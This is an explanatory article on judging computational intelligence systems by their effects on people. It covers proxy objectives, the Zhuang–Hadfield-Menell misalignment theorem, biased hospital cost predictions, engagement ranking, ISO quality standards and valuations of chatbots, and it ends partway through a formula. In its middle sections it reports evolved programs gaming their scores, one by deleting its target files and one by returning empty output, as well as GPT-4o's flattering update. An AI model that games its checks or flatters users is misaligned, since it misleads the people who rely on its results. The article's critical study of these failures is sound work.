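# Human-centred design and societal safety requirements for computational intelligence systems

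## What computational intelligence and human-centred design mean

Computational intelligence is the part of computer science that builds systems that learn from data or improve by search, usually because nobody can write down the exact procedure in advance. Its original methods are neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation. Human-centred design starts from the needs and circumstances of the people who will use a system or be affected by it, and tests designs with them. The two fields developed mostly separately. Builders of computational intelligence have usually ranked their systems by scores on a task, such as the share of images a network labels correctly, while advocates of human-centred design hold that systems should be ranked by their effects on people.

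### A field with a disputed name

The pattern-recognition researcher James Bezdek proposed the first definition of computational intelligence in 1992 and returned to it two years later in *What is computational intelligence?*. The core of the definition, which Duch quotes in *What is Computational Intelligence and what could it become?*, is that a system qualifies when it deals only with numerical, low-level data, has a component that recognises patterns, and "does not use knowledge in the AI sense". Knowledge in that sense meant facts and rules that people had written into a program. A network that has learned to read handwritten postcodes from pixels therefore qualifies, while a diagnostic program that chains together rules dictated by doctors does not.

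In a 2016 retrospective in IEEE Systems, Man, & Cybernetics Magazine, Bezdek still regarded computational intelligence as a subset of artificial intelligence. He also repeated his early warning about "seductive semantics", meaning words such as "neural", "adaptive" and "cognitive" whose everyday meanings suggest more about an algorithm than theory or evidence can support.

The field moved away from Bezdek's criteria and came to define itself by a list of methods, which Duch criticised. After reviewing the journals and books with "computational intelligence" in their titles, Duch concluded that the name was an umbrella for neural, fuzzy and evolutionary techniques plus whatever else was in fashion, "more a bag of tricks than a solid branch of science". Chess programs, for example, played at a superhuman level but fell outside the field because they relied on heuristic search, which was not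 on the list. Duch wanted to define the field instead by the problems it addresses, those for which no effective algorithm exists, either because nobody can formulate one or because every known one takes far too long on cases of realistic size. Under that definition, artificial intelligence is the part of computational intelligence that deals with reasoning, planning and language, while the rest deals with perception and control.

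Bezdek put one field inside the other, and Duch reversed the order. Zurada, Marks and Robinson (1994), in *Introduction*, argued for keeping them apart, partly because only 14 per cent of the artificial intelligence entries in a large index of publications also counted as computational intelligence. That figure came from keyword searches, so it measures vocabulary at least as much as substance. Large language models have since made the borders hard to defend. They are neural networks, which learn from text converted into numbers, yet they do the reasoning and language work that Duch assigned to the symbolic side. Keller (2022), then president of the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society, the field's professional body, recalled in *AI by Any Other Name* that its members had once tried and failed to agree on a boundary. Keller counted neural networks as fully part of both fields. In its broad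 sense, the term means systems that learn or adapt from data or search. That covers both a fuzzy-logic thermostat and a chatbot, and judging such systems does not require a finer border.

Bezdek's conditions describe the data a machine takes in, what it does with them and what it must do without, but they do not mention its users. Duch's shift from methods to problems is closer to the human-centred view, though it does not specify whose problems they are.

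### What a system optimises, and for whom

A fuzzy controller for the heating in a block of flats works from rules such as "if the room is cool and getting cooler, open the valve wide". "Cool" is a matter of degree, so a room at 17 °C might be cool to degree 0.7 and comfortable to degree 0.3, and the controller blends the outputs of its rules in proportion. According to IEEE's *Computational Intelligence*, a guide to the field, such controllers encode operators' rules of thumb that are hard to express in exact mathematics, and engineers can combine them with neural networks and adjust the range that a word like "cool" covers.

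Tuning needs an *objective function*, the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise or minimise. For the heating, it could be the squared gap between the measured temperature and 21 °C, added up over a winter. If the only sensor is in the hallway, the hallway temperature is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters, here the tenants' comfort. The controller can then score almost perfectly while a tenant in a corner flat with two outside walls is cold. A *benchmark* is a fixed test for comparing systems, such as a simulated building with one recorded winter of weather. The *user* is the caretaker who sets the controller. The tenants are *affected persons*, people whose lives a system changes, whether or not they use it.

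An evolutionary optimiser starts from a population of candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, recombines and randomly alters them, and repeats. Power companies can use one to decide how much each station should generate in each hour. The objective function is total fuel cost plus a penalty for unmet demand, and fuel cost is a proxy for the electricity's total cost to the region. The benchmark could be a published test grid with fixed demand. The users are the control room staff. The affected persons include a family living downwind of the station with the cheapest fuel. The optimiser will tend to run that station hardest because the objective function doesn't include soot.

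With a neural network that classifies breast tumours, the objective function itself contains a judgement about people. Yousef (2019), in *A Review of Statistical Learning Machines from ATR to DNA Microarrays*, describes the general method, in which the designer puts a price on each kind of error and the classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected price. Let $p$ be the probability, given the mammogram, that the tumour is malignant, $c_m$ the cost of missing a cancer and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Answering "benign" has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$, and answering "malignant" has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_f$. The cheaper answer is "malignant" whenever

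$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}.$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a cancer is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.05, and the same network flags many more women for further tests. The designer cannot learn from mammograms, however many there are, whether nineteen is the right number. A designer who maximises the share of correct answers has treated the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. The benchmark here is a set of labelled mammograms held back from training, and the label is a proxy for how the patient fares in the end. The radiologist is the user, and the patient is the affected person.

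### Three levels of judgement

Evaluators can judge the tumour classifier alone, by its error rate on the held-back mammograms, or together with its user, by whether radiologists who see its output diagnose better than they did without it. They can also look at the wider society, asking whether fewer women die, how many undergo needless biopsies, who pays, and whether the errors fall mostly on one group.

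The central claim of the human-centred view is that a system should be judged by its results for users and society. A score for the model alone matters only as evidence about those results. Accuracy is still important, since a classifier that does no better than chance is unlikely to help a radiologist, but a higher score does not establish that a system is better without an examination of how it affects people.

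Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes a finer hierarchy that runs from a single human–AI pair through the organisation and the wider ecosystem of interacting systems to society. All four levels belong to the upper two described above, and the hierarchy leaves out the model without a person. Xu argues that improving an algorithm, or even one human–AI pair, is not enough if the organisation or society around it is badly arranged.

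Testing the model alone isn't enough to decide whether a hospital should buy the classifier, but there are good reasons to do it. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, and they measure something the designer controls, whereas deaths from breast cancer depend on screening rates, surgeons and much else. Effects outside the model are even harder to assess for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of kinds of user and no single surrounding society.

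The claim that both the user and society count also leaves open which should take priority when their interests conflict. For example, a navigation app might save each driver four minutes by sending all of them past a primary school.

### Where the idea came from

The claim is older than the current wave of AI. Part of its history dates to the 1970s, when manufacturers were replacing skilled lathe operators with numerically controlled machines. A programmer in an office described the cut in symbolic commands, and the person at the machine had little left to decide. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) saw this as an extension of Taylorism, or "scientific management", which moves all thinking from the workshop to the managers. Cooley cited a trade-press report that the ideal operator for such equipment had a mental age of twelve.

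The alternative Cooley described kept the computer but changed its role. The turner watches a display of the workpiece and the cutting tool, and guides the tool with a crank or joystick until the cut on the screen is right. This gives the machine its instructions, so the turner needs no programming language and continues to use the skill. Large companies showed little enthusiasm, which Cooley attributed to politics rather than technology. He offered no comparison of costs, however, so the reason may have been commercial.

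Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, had reached a similar position from office work. From about 1968 he and his colleagues developed software for designing control systems, with graphic displays that helped the designer assess stability and speed of response and see how to improve them. By Cooley's account, Rosenbrock thought engineers could either accept the designer's skill and provide better tools for it, or break the work into a sequence of simple choices that someone with less training could make. Cooley's example of the second approach was a program that let architects arrange only predetermined building elements. Architects at a local authority reported that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find normal design work because employers considered them deskilled. This is an anecdote from a meeting, but it describes a harm that testing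 the software's drawings would not have revealed.

Cooley had also asked what technology should be for. He took part in a plan that workers at the British manufacturer Lucas published in 1976. According to Right Livelihood's *Mike Cooley*, it listed 150 products that the company could make, including kidney dialysis machines and heat pumps. Management rejected the plan. The European Economic Community later put £3.8 million into a human-centred manufacturing system in which, as Cooley wrote, the worker would "dominate the machine rather than the other way round". According to the project's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the partners demonstrated the system at a Rolls-Royce plant and two other sites, and identified areas where human skill could be more effective than conventional automation. The entry shows that the system could be built and that companies installing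 it had to change their organisation, training and finances as well as their machines, but it contains no figures for output or cost.

Human-centred design also developed separately in personal computing. Computers of the early 1980s suited experts but confused most other people, and Xu traces human-centred design in this setting to Donald Norman's work in 1986. It was concerned more with whether ordinary people could use the machine than with whether skilled people would keep their craft.

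Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the claim in its broadest form in 2016. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research designed Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence to assess the field about every five years for at least a century. A panel of seventeen wrote its first report, on life in North American cities in 2030. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, quote the report's key sentence, which judges AI applications by "the value they create for human lives". The panel placed it in the policy section and concluded from it that people should be able to understand AI systems, take part in their use and come to trust them. The sentence carries weight as a statement of principle by prominent researchers, but it is unfinished as a measure because it gives no unit for value and no rule for adding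 up value across different people. Grosz and Stone, who led the project's standing committee and its panel, concede that haste left the panel less diverse in geography and discipline than they had wanted.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for work on user interfaces, turned the principle into advice for designers from 2020 onwards. As Xu summarises it, Shneiderman distinguishes emulating human abilities from making useful applications, two goals that AI researchers tend to confuse. This confusion leads designers to build a simulated teammate where a powerful tool or a remotely operated device would serve better. Shneiderman prefers the tool, and argues that a system can be highly automated and still give people a high degree of control.

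### Three meanings of "human-centred"

The term "human-centred" has at least three meanings. It can describe a *design process*, in which designers start from the needs and circumstances of the people who will use a system or be affected by it, and test designs with them. It can describe a *goal*, that the system should benefit people and be judged by its effects on them. It can also express a *demand for human control*, meaning that people must be able to understand, correct, override or stop the system. Norman's tradition is mainly about process, the One Hundred Year Study sentence is about the goal, and Rosenbrock and Cooley emphasise control most. Xu combines all three by asking for AI that is developed "for" and "with" humans, who keep the final authority.

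A human-centred design process, user control and good outcomes for users do not always occur together. A gambling company can follow a human-centred process, interviewing players and testing every screen with them, and still produce an app that ruins many of them. An implanted defibrillator shocks a failing heart without its wearer's permission, which limits the wearer's moment-to-moment control but benefits them greatly. A caretaker in a block of flats may be able to override the heating at any time, yet a corner flat may still be cold.

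Bezdek's warning about seductive words also applies to "human-centred". A company that calls its product human-centred may have only a round of user interviews or a stop button to show for it. Interviews are evidence about the design process, and a working stop button is evidence about control. Neither shows whether anyone is better off, which can only be learned by finding out what happened to the people the product affected.

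## Why a high score does not show that a system is useful

In mild weather, the only fault in scoring the heating controller by hallway temperature is that the score leaves out the cold corner flat. In a hard frost, when the boiler can't heat the whole building, the controller may hold the hallway at exactly 21 °C by diverting heat from the flats. In that case, a better optimiser raises the score while making the tenants colder.

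### How a partial objective does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which this is bound to happen. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1,\dots,s_L$, and has a continuous utility function $U(s)$ that increases with each of them. The person can change the world only through a machine, which is given a proxy utility function $\tilde U$ that covers only $J<L$ of the attributes. A state is possible only if it satisfies the constraint $C(s)\le 0$. The function $C$ also increases with every attribute, so all of them draw on the same limited resources. Each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The machine changes the world step by step until proxy utility is as high as the constraint allows.

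Suppose a video service fills 100 slots a week for each viewer, with $x$ slots of entertainment and $y$ of local news, so $x+y=100$. The viewer's utility is $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$, so each extra slot of either kind adds less than the one before. The proxy measures only $x$.

| $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ | Viewer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
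| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The proxy improves all the way down the table. Utility rises until $x=50$ and then falls. Moving one slot from news to entertainment changes utility by roughly

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}}-\frac{1}{2\sqrt{y}},$$

which is about +0.06 at $x=20$, zero at $x=50$ and −0.17 at $x=95$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call each of these terms a *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute. A trial that ran from $x=20$ to $x=50$ would have found that a higher score meant happier viewers, and it would have been right about that stretch.

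The first theorem is that if the process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If any more of a missing attribute were left, the machine could give up a little of it to gain more of an attribute the proxy includes. In the example, local news disappears, though this need not be a disaster, since utility is still 10.

The main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. For every utility level $u$, the set of possible states at least as good as $u$ must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, as when each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough floor. Then fully optimising any fixed proxy that omits an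 attribute pushes utility below $u$, however low $u$ is. In the video example, the floor is zero slots, so the damage stops at 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. When the proxy contained the first two, total utility rose, levelled off and then dropped below its starting point. The same eventually happened with every other pair.

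The theorem is narrower than the claim that proxies do harm. It describes the eventual result of optimizing a fixed objective without limit. It doesn't estimate how long optimization remains beneficial, or whether a real system would ever reach the point where it becomes harmful. The theorem assumes that improving one thing takes something from another. It models only one person, so it has no bearing on conflicts between people. Harm is also no longer guaranteed once that person can switch the machine off or replace the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the proxy raise utility if the machine wastes no resources and the proxy contains the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities. The person then has to keep revising the proxy as the world changes.

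### Scores with a cheaper route

Evolutionary computation offers unusually clear examples, because researchers write out the full objective function (called the *fitness function* in this field) and can watch what evolves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. In work from 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop legs or a snake-like crawl, but at first he got tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over.

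Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jumped. After some scored well merely by being tall, he redefined fitness as the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. Some of the next creatures scored almost ten times higher than earlier ones, which looked like a success until Krcah watched them move. Each had a heavy head on a long pole, and it toppled head first so that its foot swung into the air.

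GenProg repairs faulty code by evolving it, and its fitness function is the number of tests the code passes. One test checked whether a broken sorting program's output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared the output with target files. One evolved program deleted those files, and it and its competitors then all received perfect scores. An optimiser for lens systems produced a design that outperformed two earlier ones by a factor of two but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick.

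Unlike in the theorem, these systems did not drain a shared resource. They found an easier way to score well than the one their designers intended. Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories from 90 submissions, so we can't tell from their collection how often this happens, though they think it is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises researchers. Most of the failures were also easy to spot and fix. A misdirected hospital programme would be harder to notice than a toppling pole.

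### Health costs in place of health needs

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, outputs and objective function of one commercial tool, along with the patients' later health records. Outsiders rarely get this access. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically flagged anyone above the 97th percentile for its programme.

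At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The software did not use race as an input. Its designers had trained it to predict next year's medical costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. Among the top 5 per cent of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But for the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other barriers to care, such as transport, work and distrust of doctors, and on how doctors treat Black patients. Because the score predicted costs, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the designers had chosen the wrong thing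 to predict.

To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of flagged patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then trained three new predictors on the same kind of data, each with a different target, and examined the patients each one placed in the top 3 per cent.

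| What the predictor was trained to predict | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A purchaser who looked only at predictive performance might have found any of the three models acceptable, yet the choice of target nearly doubled the Black share of the top-scoring group. Doctors made the enrolment decisions but corrected little of this disparity. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

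The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84 per cent.

Diagnosed chronic conditions are also a proxy, since a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor. But blood pressure readings and laboratory tests supported the main finding by showing that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia. The study's main limitation is that it assumes, as the hospitals did, that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. It did not follow patients to find out whether a fairer score made anyone healthier.

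### What people click and what they say they want

Unlike the hospital patients, who never used the software that ranked them, social media users supply the ranking system's objective through their behaviour. Twitter, since renamed X, chose posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger or otherwise engage. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this gave users what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each user, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

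Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets ranked by engagement to the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued the political tweets that the algorithm picked less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's choices contained more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 standard deviations) and, among political tweets, much more anger (0.75). After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents.

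These effects are modest and come from a single point in time. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged tweets in a survey rather than while scrolling. Milli and colleagues also cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant change in political hostility. The study best supports the narrow point that the same ranking can satisfy users on average but disappoint them on one important kind of content, a difference that an overall engagement figure would hide.

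A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), helps explain where the mismatch comes from. The researchers asked 715 American X users in late 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition or care for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The available posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted among those posts correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication the promoted values slightly matched those of Republicans.

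Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, probably because people often reply to argue. Yet X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The data on individual behaviour came from only 149 people, and the study did not test the mechanism causally. If the mechanism is right, part of the problem is that an angry reply is treated as a request for more of the same.

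### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback.

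OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last stage of training, in which the company rates a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The company published no measurements of how much each change contributed.

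The review before launch is more revealing than the training error. The new model scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small share of users seemed to like it in a trial. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process and released the model because the evaluation and trial results were good. It later called this "the wrong call". The two sets of results were consistent, but neither the evaluations nor the trial could detect the problem, so adding more users to the trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake.

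Flattery can also harm people who never see the chat and so cannot rate it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. In one of its experiments, described in detail in the 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who used the flattering model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the responses 9 per cent higher in quality and were more inclined to use the model again. The experiment recorded people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they later apologised.

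### The case for scores

Designers have no alternative to using proxies. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* notes that users of a platform like Twitter write around 400 million posts a day and each reads a few hundred. The goal of keeping people entertained does not help the platform choose between two particular posts, so it needs something it can measure for each one. Critics need proxies too. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced one proxy with another, and Milli and colleagues used answers to a survey question. It is therefore not much of a criticism to say that a system optimises a proxy. But the hospital case shows that proxies with almost the same predictive accuracy can lead to very different treatment of people, and a designer only finds this out by comparing them with some other measure of what matters.

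A bolder defence is that usage is the best evidence of what people want. Economists have often trusted choices over survey answers, because people may give answers that sound good and then behave differently. The Twitter results partly support this view, since the engagement ranking came out slightly ahead overall and likes and reposts tracked people's values. Overruling users may also be condescending. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude gave more thumbs-up than usual to exchanges that the researchers judged to have moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This could mean that quick ratings are a poor guide to people's interests, or that many people want to hand over decisions.

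Usage data cannot show which reading is right, because users would click the same way under either. The data also leave out people who are affected but aren't users, such as the patients whom the hospital software ranked. Usage therefore deserves weight when users bear most of the consequences themselves and can judge them quickly. Both conditions hold for a person choosing a film, but neither does for someone asking a chatbot whether to leave a spouse.

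The defence based on general capability is harder to answer. Developers trained the first large language models to predict the next word of a text, and people then used them for translation, programming and many other tasks that the objective did not include. Lehman and colleagues describe a category of evolved solutions that went beyond what the experimenters thought possible. In the video example, suppose a more capable system doubles the slots from 100 to 200 and, still following its proxy, gives all of them to entertainment. Utility is then $\sqrt{200}\approx 14.1$, the highest possible with 100 slots, so the gain in capability was big enough to make up for a badly chosen objective.

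That holds only if entertainment can substitute for news. If utility were $\sqrt{x}\times\sqrt{y}$, it would be zero whenever there was no news, no matter how many slots there were. Some goods can't be substituted either. For example, a patient who misses out on care gains nothing when the hospital's cost predictions improve. Extra capability can also lead to uses that nobody planned for or tested. OpenAI found that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, though the company had not made this use a primary focus. Many of them may well have benefited, but this was also where flattery could do the most damage, and the company did not test for it before launch.

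## How benefit to society is defined and calculated

Researchers needed a second measure, chronic illness, to show that predicted cost had misled American hospitals. Anyone who claims that a system benefits society needs a similar measure for everyone the system affects. Standards bodies have defined benefit, and economists and medical statisticians have developed ways to calculate it. Each calculation requires a judgement about how much weight to give each gain or harm, and changing those weights can reverse the ranking of two systems.

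### What the standards define

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define *quality in use* in their standard *Quality-in-use model* (ISO/IEC 25019, 2023) as how far a system, in a specified context of use, meets or exceeds stakeholders' needs to achieve beneficial goals or outcomes. The context includes the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and their physical, social and cultural surroundings. The same tumour classifier can therefore have high quality in use at a hospital with three radiologists and low quality in use at a clinic with none.

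The model has three characteristics, and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, a guide to the standard, lists their parts. *Beneficialness* is the benefit that results from use, including usability, accessibility and suitability. *Freedom from risk* is how far the system reduces risks to money, health, human life, the environment and society. *Acceptability* is how favourably people respond to the system, including whether they have good grounds to trust it. Separating benefit from acceptability is useful. For example, some users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, which is evidence of acceptability but only weak evidence of benefit.

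The 2023 model also separates a system's "effect" on its direct users from its "influence" on other stakeholders, so an assessor of the heating system would have to consider both the caretaker and the tenants. The definitions exclude embedded software, which would rule out a fuzzy controller built into a boiler. A bigger limitation is that the model defines terms but provides no numbers. According to *Measurement and quantification of quality characteristics in quality-in-use*, methods for measuring beneficialness and acceptability still had to be developed after the revision.

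A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25059, adapts these models to AI. ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025) is the draft of its second edition. National bodies finished voting on it in March 2026, and publication is due in 2027. Under quality in use, the draft adds transparency and the reduction of societal and ethical risks. The latter covers fairness, privacy, labour practices and respect for the rule of law. Under product quality, it adds qualities such as robustness and how easily people can intervene in time. For some of these qualities, more is not always better. A system that adapts more readily to new data often gives better results, but the draft notes that it can also become more likely to repeat unhelpful choices.

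The ISO/IEC technical report *Beneficial AI systems* (TR 21221, 2025) comes closest to defining benefit. Its premise is that people see an AI system as beneficial when it meets its specification, they can trust it, and its operators use it responsibly for a clear purpose, so that its stakeholders gain more than they lose over the long run. It lists eight kinds of benefit: functional, personal, societal, cultural, intellectual, economic, environmental and social. It groups stakeholders into those who make the system, those who use it and those it affects.

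The weak point is the word "perceive", since people can be wrong about what benefits them. The report's examples also show how easy it is to leave someone out. In one, an AI system scans wind turbine blades for defects and flags the parts that need a human check, so an inspector can process four or five blades a day instead of one. The entry counts reduced labour as value to the manufacturer and lists local residents, utility companies and energy customers as the affected community. It omits the inspectors, some of whom the manufacturer may no longer need.

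### Benefits without a common unit

ISO/IEC starts by defining value as benefit minus cost, then explains why this equation is hard to use. If an AI system helped preserve a nearly lost language, for example, the benefit would be cultural, while the costs would be computing, storage and tutors' time, and there is no agreed rate for converting between them. ISO/IEC therefore advises treating value as a set of components rather than a single number.

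Philosophers call such benefits *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them. One reply is that people trade them off whenever they make a choice. A ministry that spends £1 million on the language system instead of school meals has acted as if the language were worth at least as much as the meals. But it may not have measured either benefit, and the next minister could choose the opposite on the same evidence. A list of components settles a comparison only when one system is at least as good as the other on every component and better on at least one. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much of one benefit to give up for another. If they write down that rate, other people can see it and object to it, though it may still be wrong.

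In *cost-benefit analysis*, economists value gains and losses in money, usually by estimating what people would pay for a gain or accept as compensation for a loss. Suppose that each year, the optimiser that schedules power stations saves electricity customers £3 million in fuel but causes £2 million of damage to the health of people downwind by running the cheapest station harder. In the analysis, the net gain is £1 million a year.

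In the late 1930s, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks defended sums like this by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Their test does not require the winners to pay this compensation. If customers keep the whole £3 million, the family next to the power station gets more soot and a slightly lower bill.

The same gap can open across a whole economy. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) describes an interactive tool that Anthropic built for exploring economic scenarios. In the most extreme scenario, GDP grows at more than seven times its current pace, nearly 14 per cent of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told NPR that growth on that scale would give governments options that are unimaginable today and that they "should get ready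 to spend". The study does not predict which scenario will happen. In the most extreme one, a cost-benefit total could be hugely positive even if governments spent nothing on the people who lost their jobs.

### What Americans would accept to give up chatbots

Most people pay nothing for AI chatbots, so GDP captures little of the value they get from them. Economists try to measure this value with *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its actual price. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimated it for the United States in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 users whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT for a month in return for a payment. They offered each person one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500.

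The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers. If $m$ is the sum offered, the probability that a user accepts it is

$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \Lambda(\alpha+\beta\ln m),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the answers. One minus this probability is the share of users who would turn the sum down. Adding up that share over all sums from zero to $500 gives the average valuation:

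$$\bar v=\int_0^{500}\bigl[1-\Lambda(\alpha+\beta\ln m)\bigr]\,dm .$$

The average valuation was $124.50 a month. Multiplying this by 115 million adult users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year. The team's online tracker, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, has a newer estimate of $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The rise since March came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly.

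*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effect on national productivity growth has so far been small. These figures are compatible with that finding, because a free answer to a question about a rash may be worth a lot to the person who asked but adds almost nothing to measured output.

The total depends heavily on a minority of users. Half of all users would give up AI for a month for about $11, and using that figure instead of the average would reduce the total to $16 billion a year. The economist Paul Krugman could cite the $11 figure to support his argument that hardly any of AI's benefits reach ordinary Americans. Noah Smith, also an economist, replies in Noahpinion's *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that consumers are among those who already gain, and he could cite the total.

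The answers were also hypothetical, and the sample may have over-represented keen users. A quarter of respondents had access to a paid subscription, which would be about 14 per cent of American adults if the sample were typical. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found from card records covering 174 million consumers that about 2.9 per cent were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Employers and relatives probably pay for some of the other subscriptions, but the gap between the two figures is large. However, 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation ignores anything they would have wanted above that, which lowers the estimate.

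Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that theirs is not a full welfare analysis. It leaves out company profits and side effects such as digital addiction, lost expertise and changes in the pace of scientific discovery. *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households* (Bharwani, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, argues that AI is also shifting costs onto households through fraud, algorithmic pricing and higher electricity bills, all of which can affect households that never use a chatbot.

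Another difficulty is that the question asks each user to imagine giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A job applicant might demand $200 to give up a chatbot because the other applicants have one, even though the applicants might be no worse off if nobody had one. Adding up their valuations would then overstate what the technology is worth to them as a group.

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which consumers choose between content made by people and content made by AI, and suffer from "information pollution" as the volume of AI content grows. In this model, making AI content cheaper can lower both prices and total welfare. This happens only when the nuisance from pollution exceeds a critical strength, because the loss from consumers at the top of the market who stop buying is then larger than the gain to those at the bottom. Lower prices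 are therefore not enough to establish a benefit.

### Whose gains count, and with what weight

A total benefit in dollars counts every dollar equally, whoever receives it. Rich people can usually pay more for the same improvement, so their preferences tend to count for more. This may matter little for chatbots, since Brynjolfsson's team found that valuations were only weakly related to income, but it would matter a great deal when deciding which neighbourhood should have a power station.

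A *social welfare function* puts the weights in the open:

$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,u_i .$$

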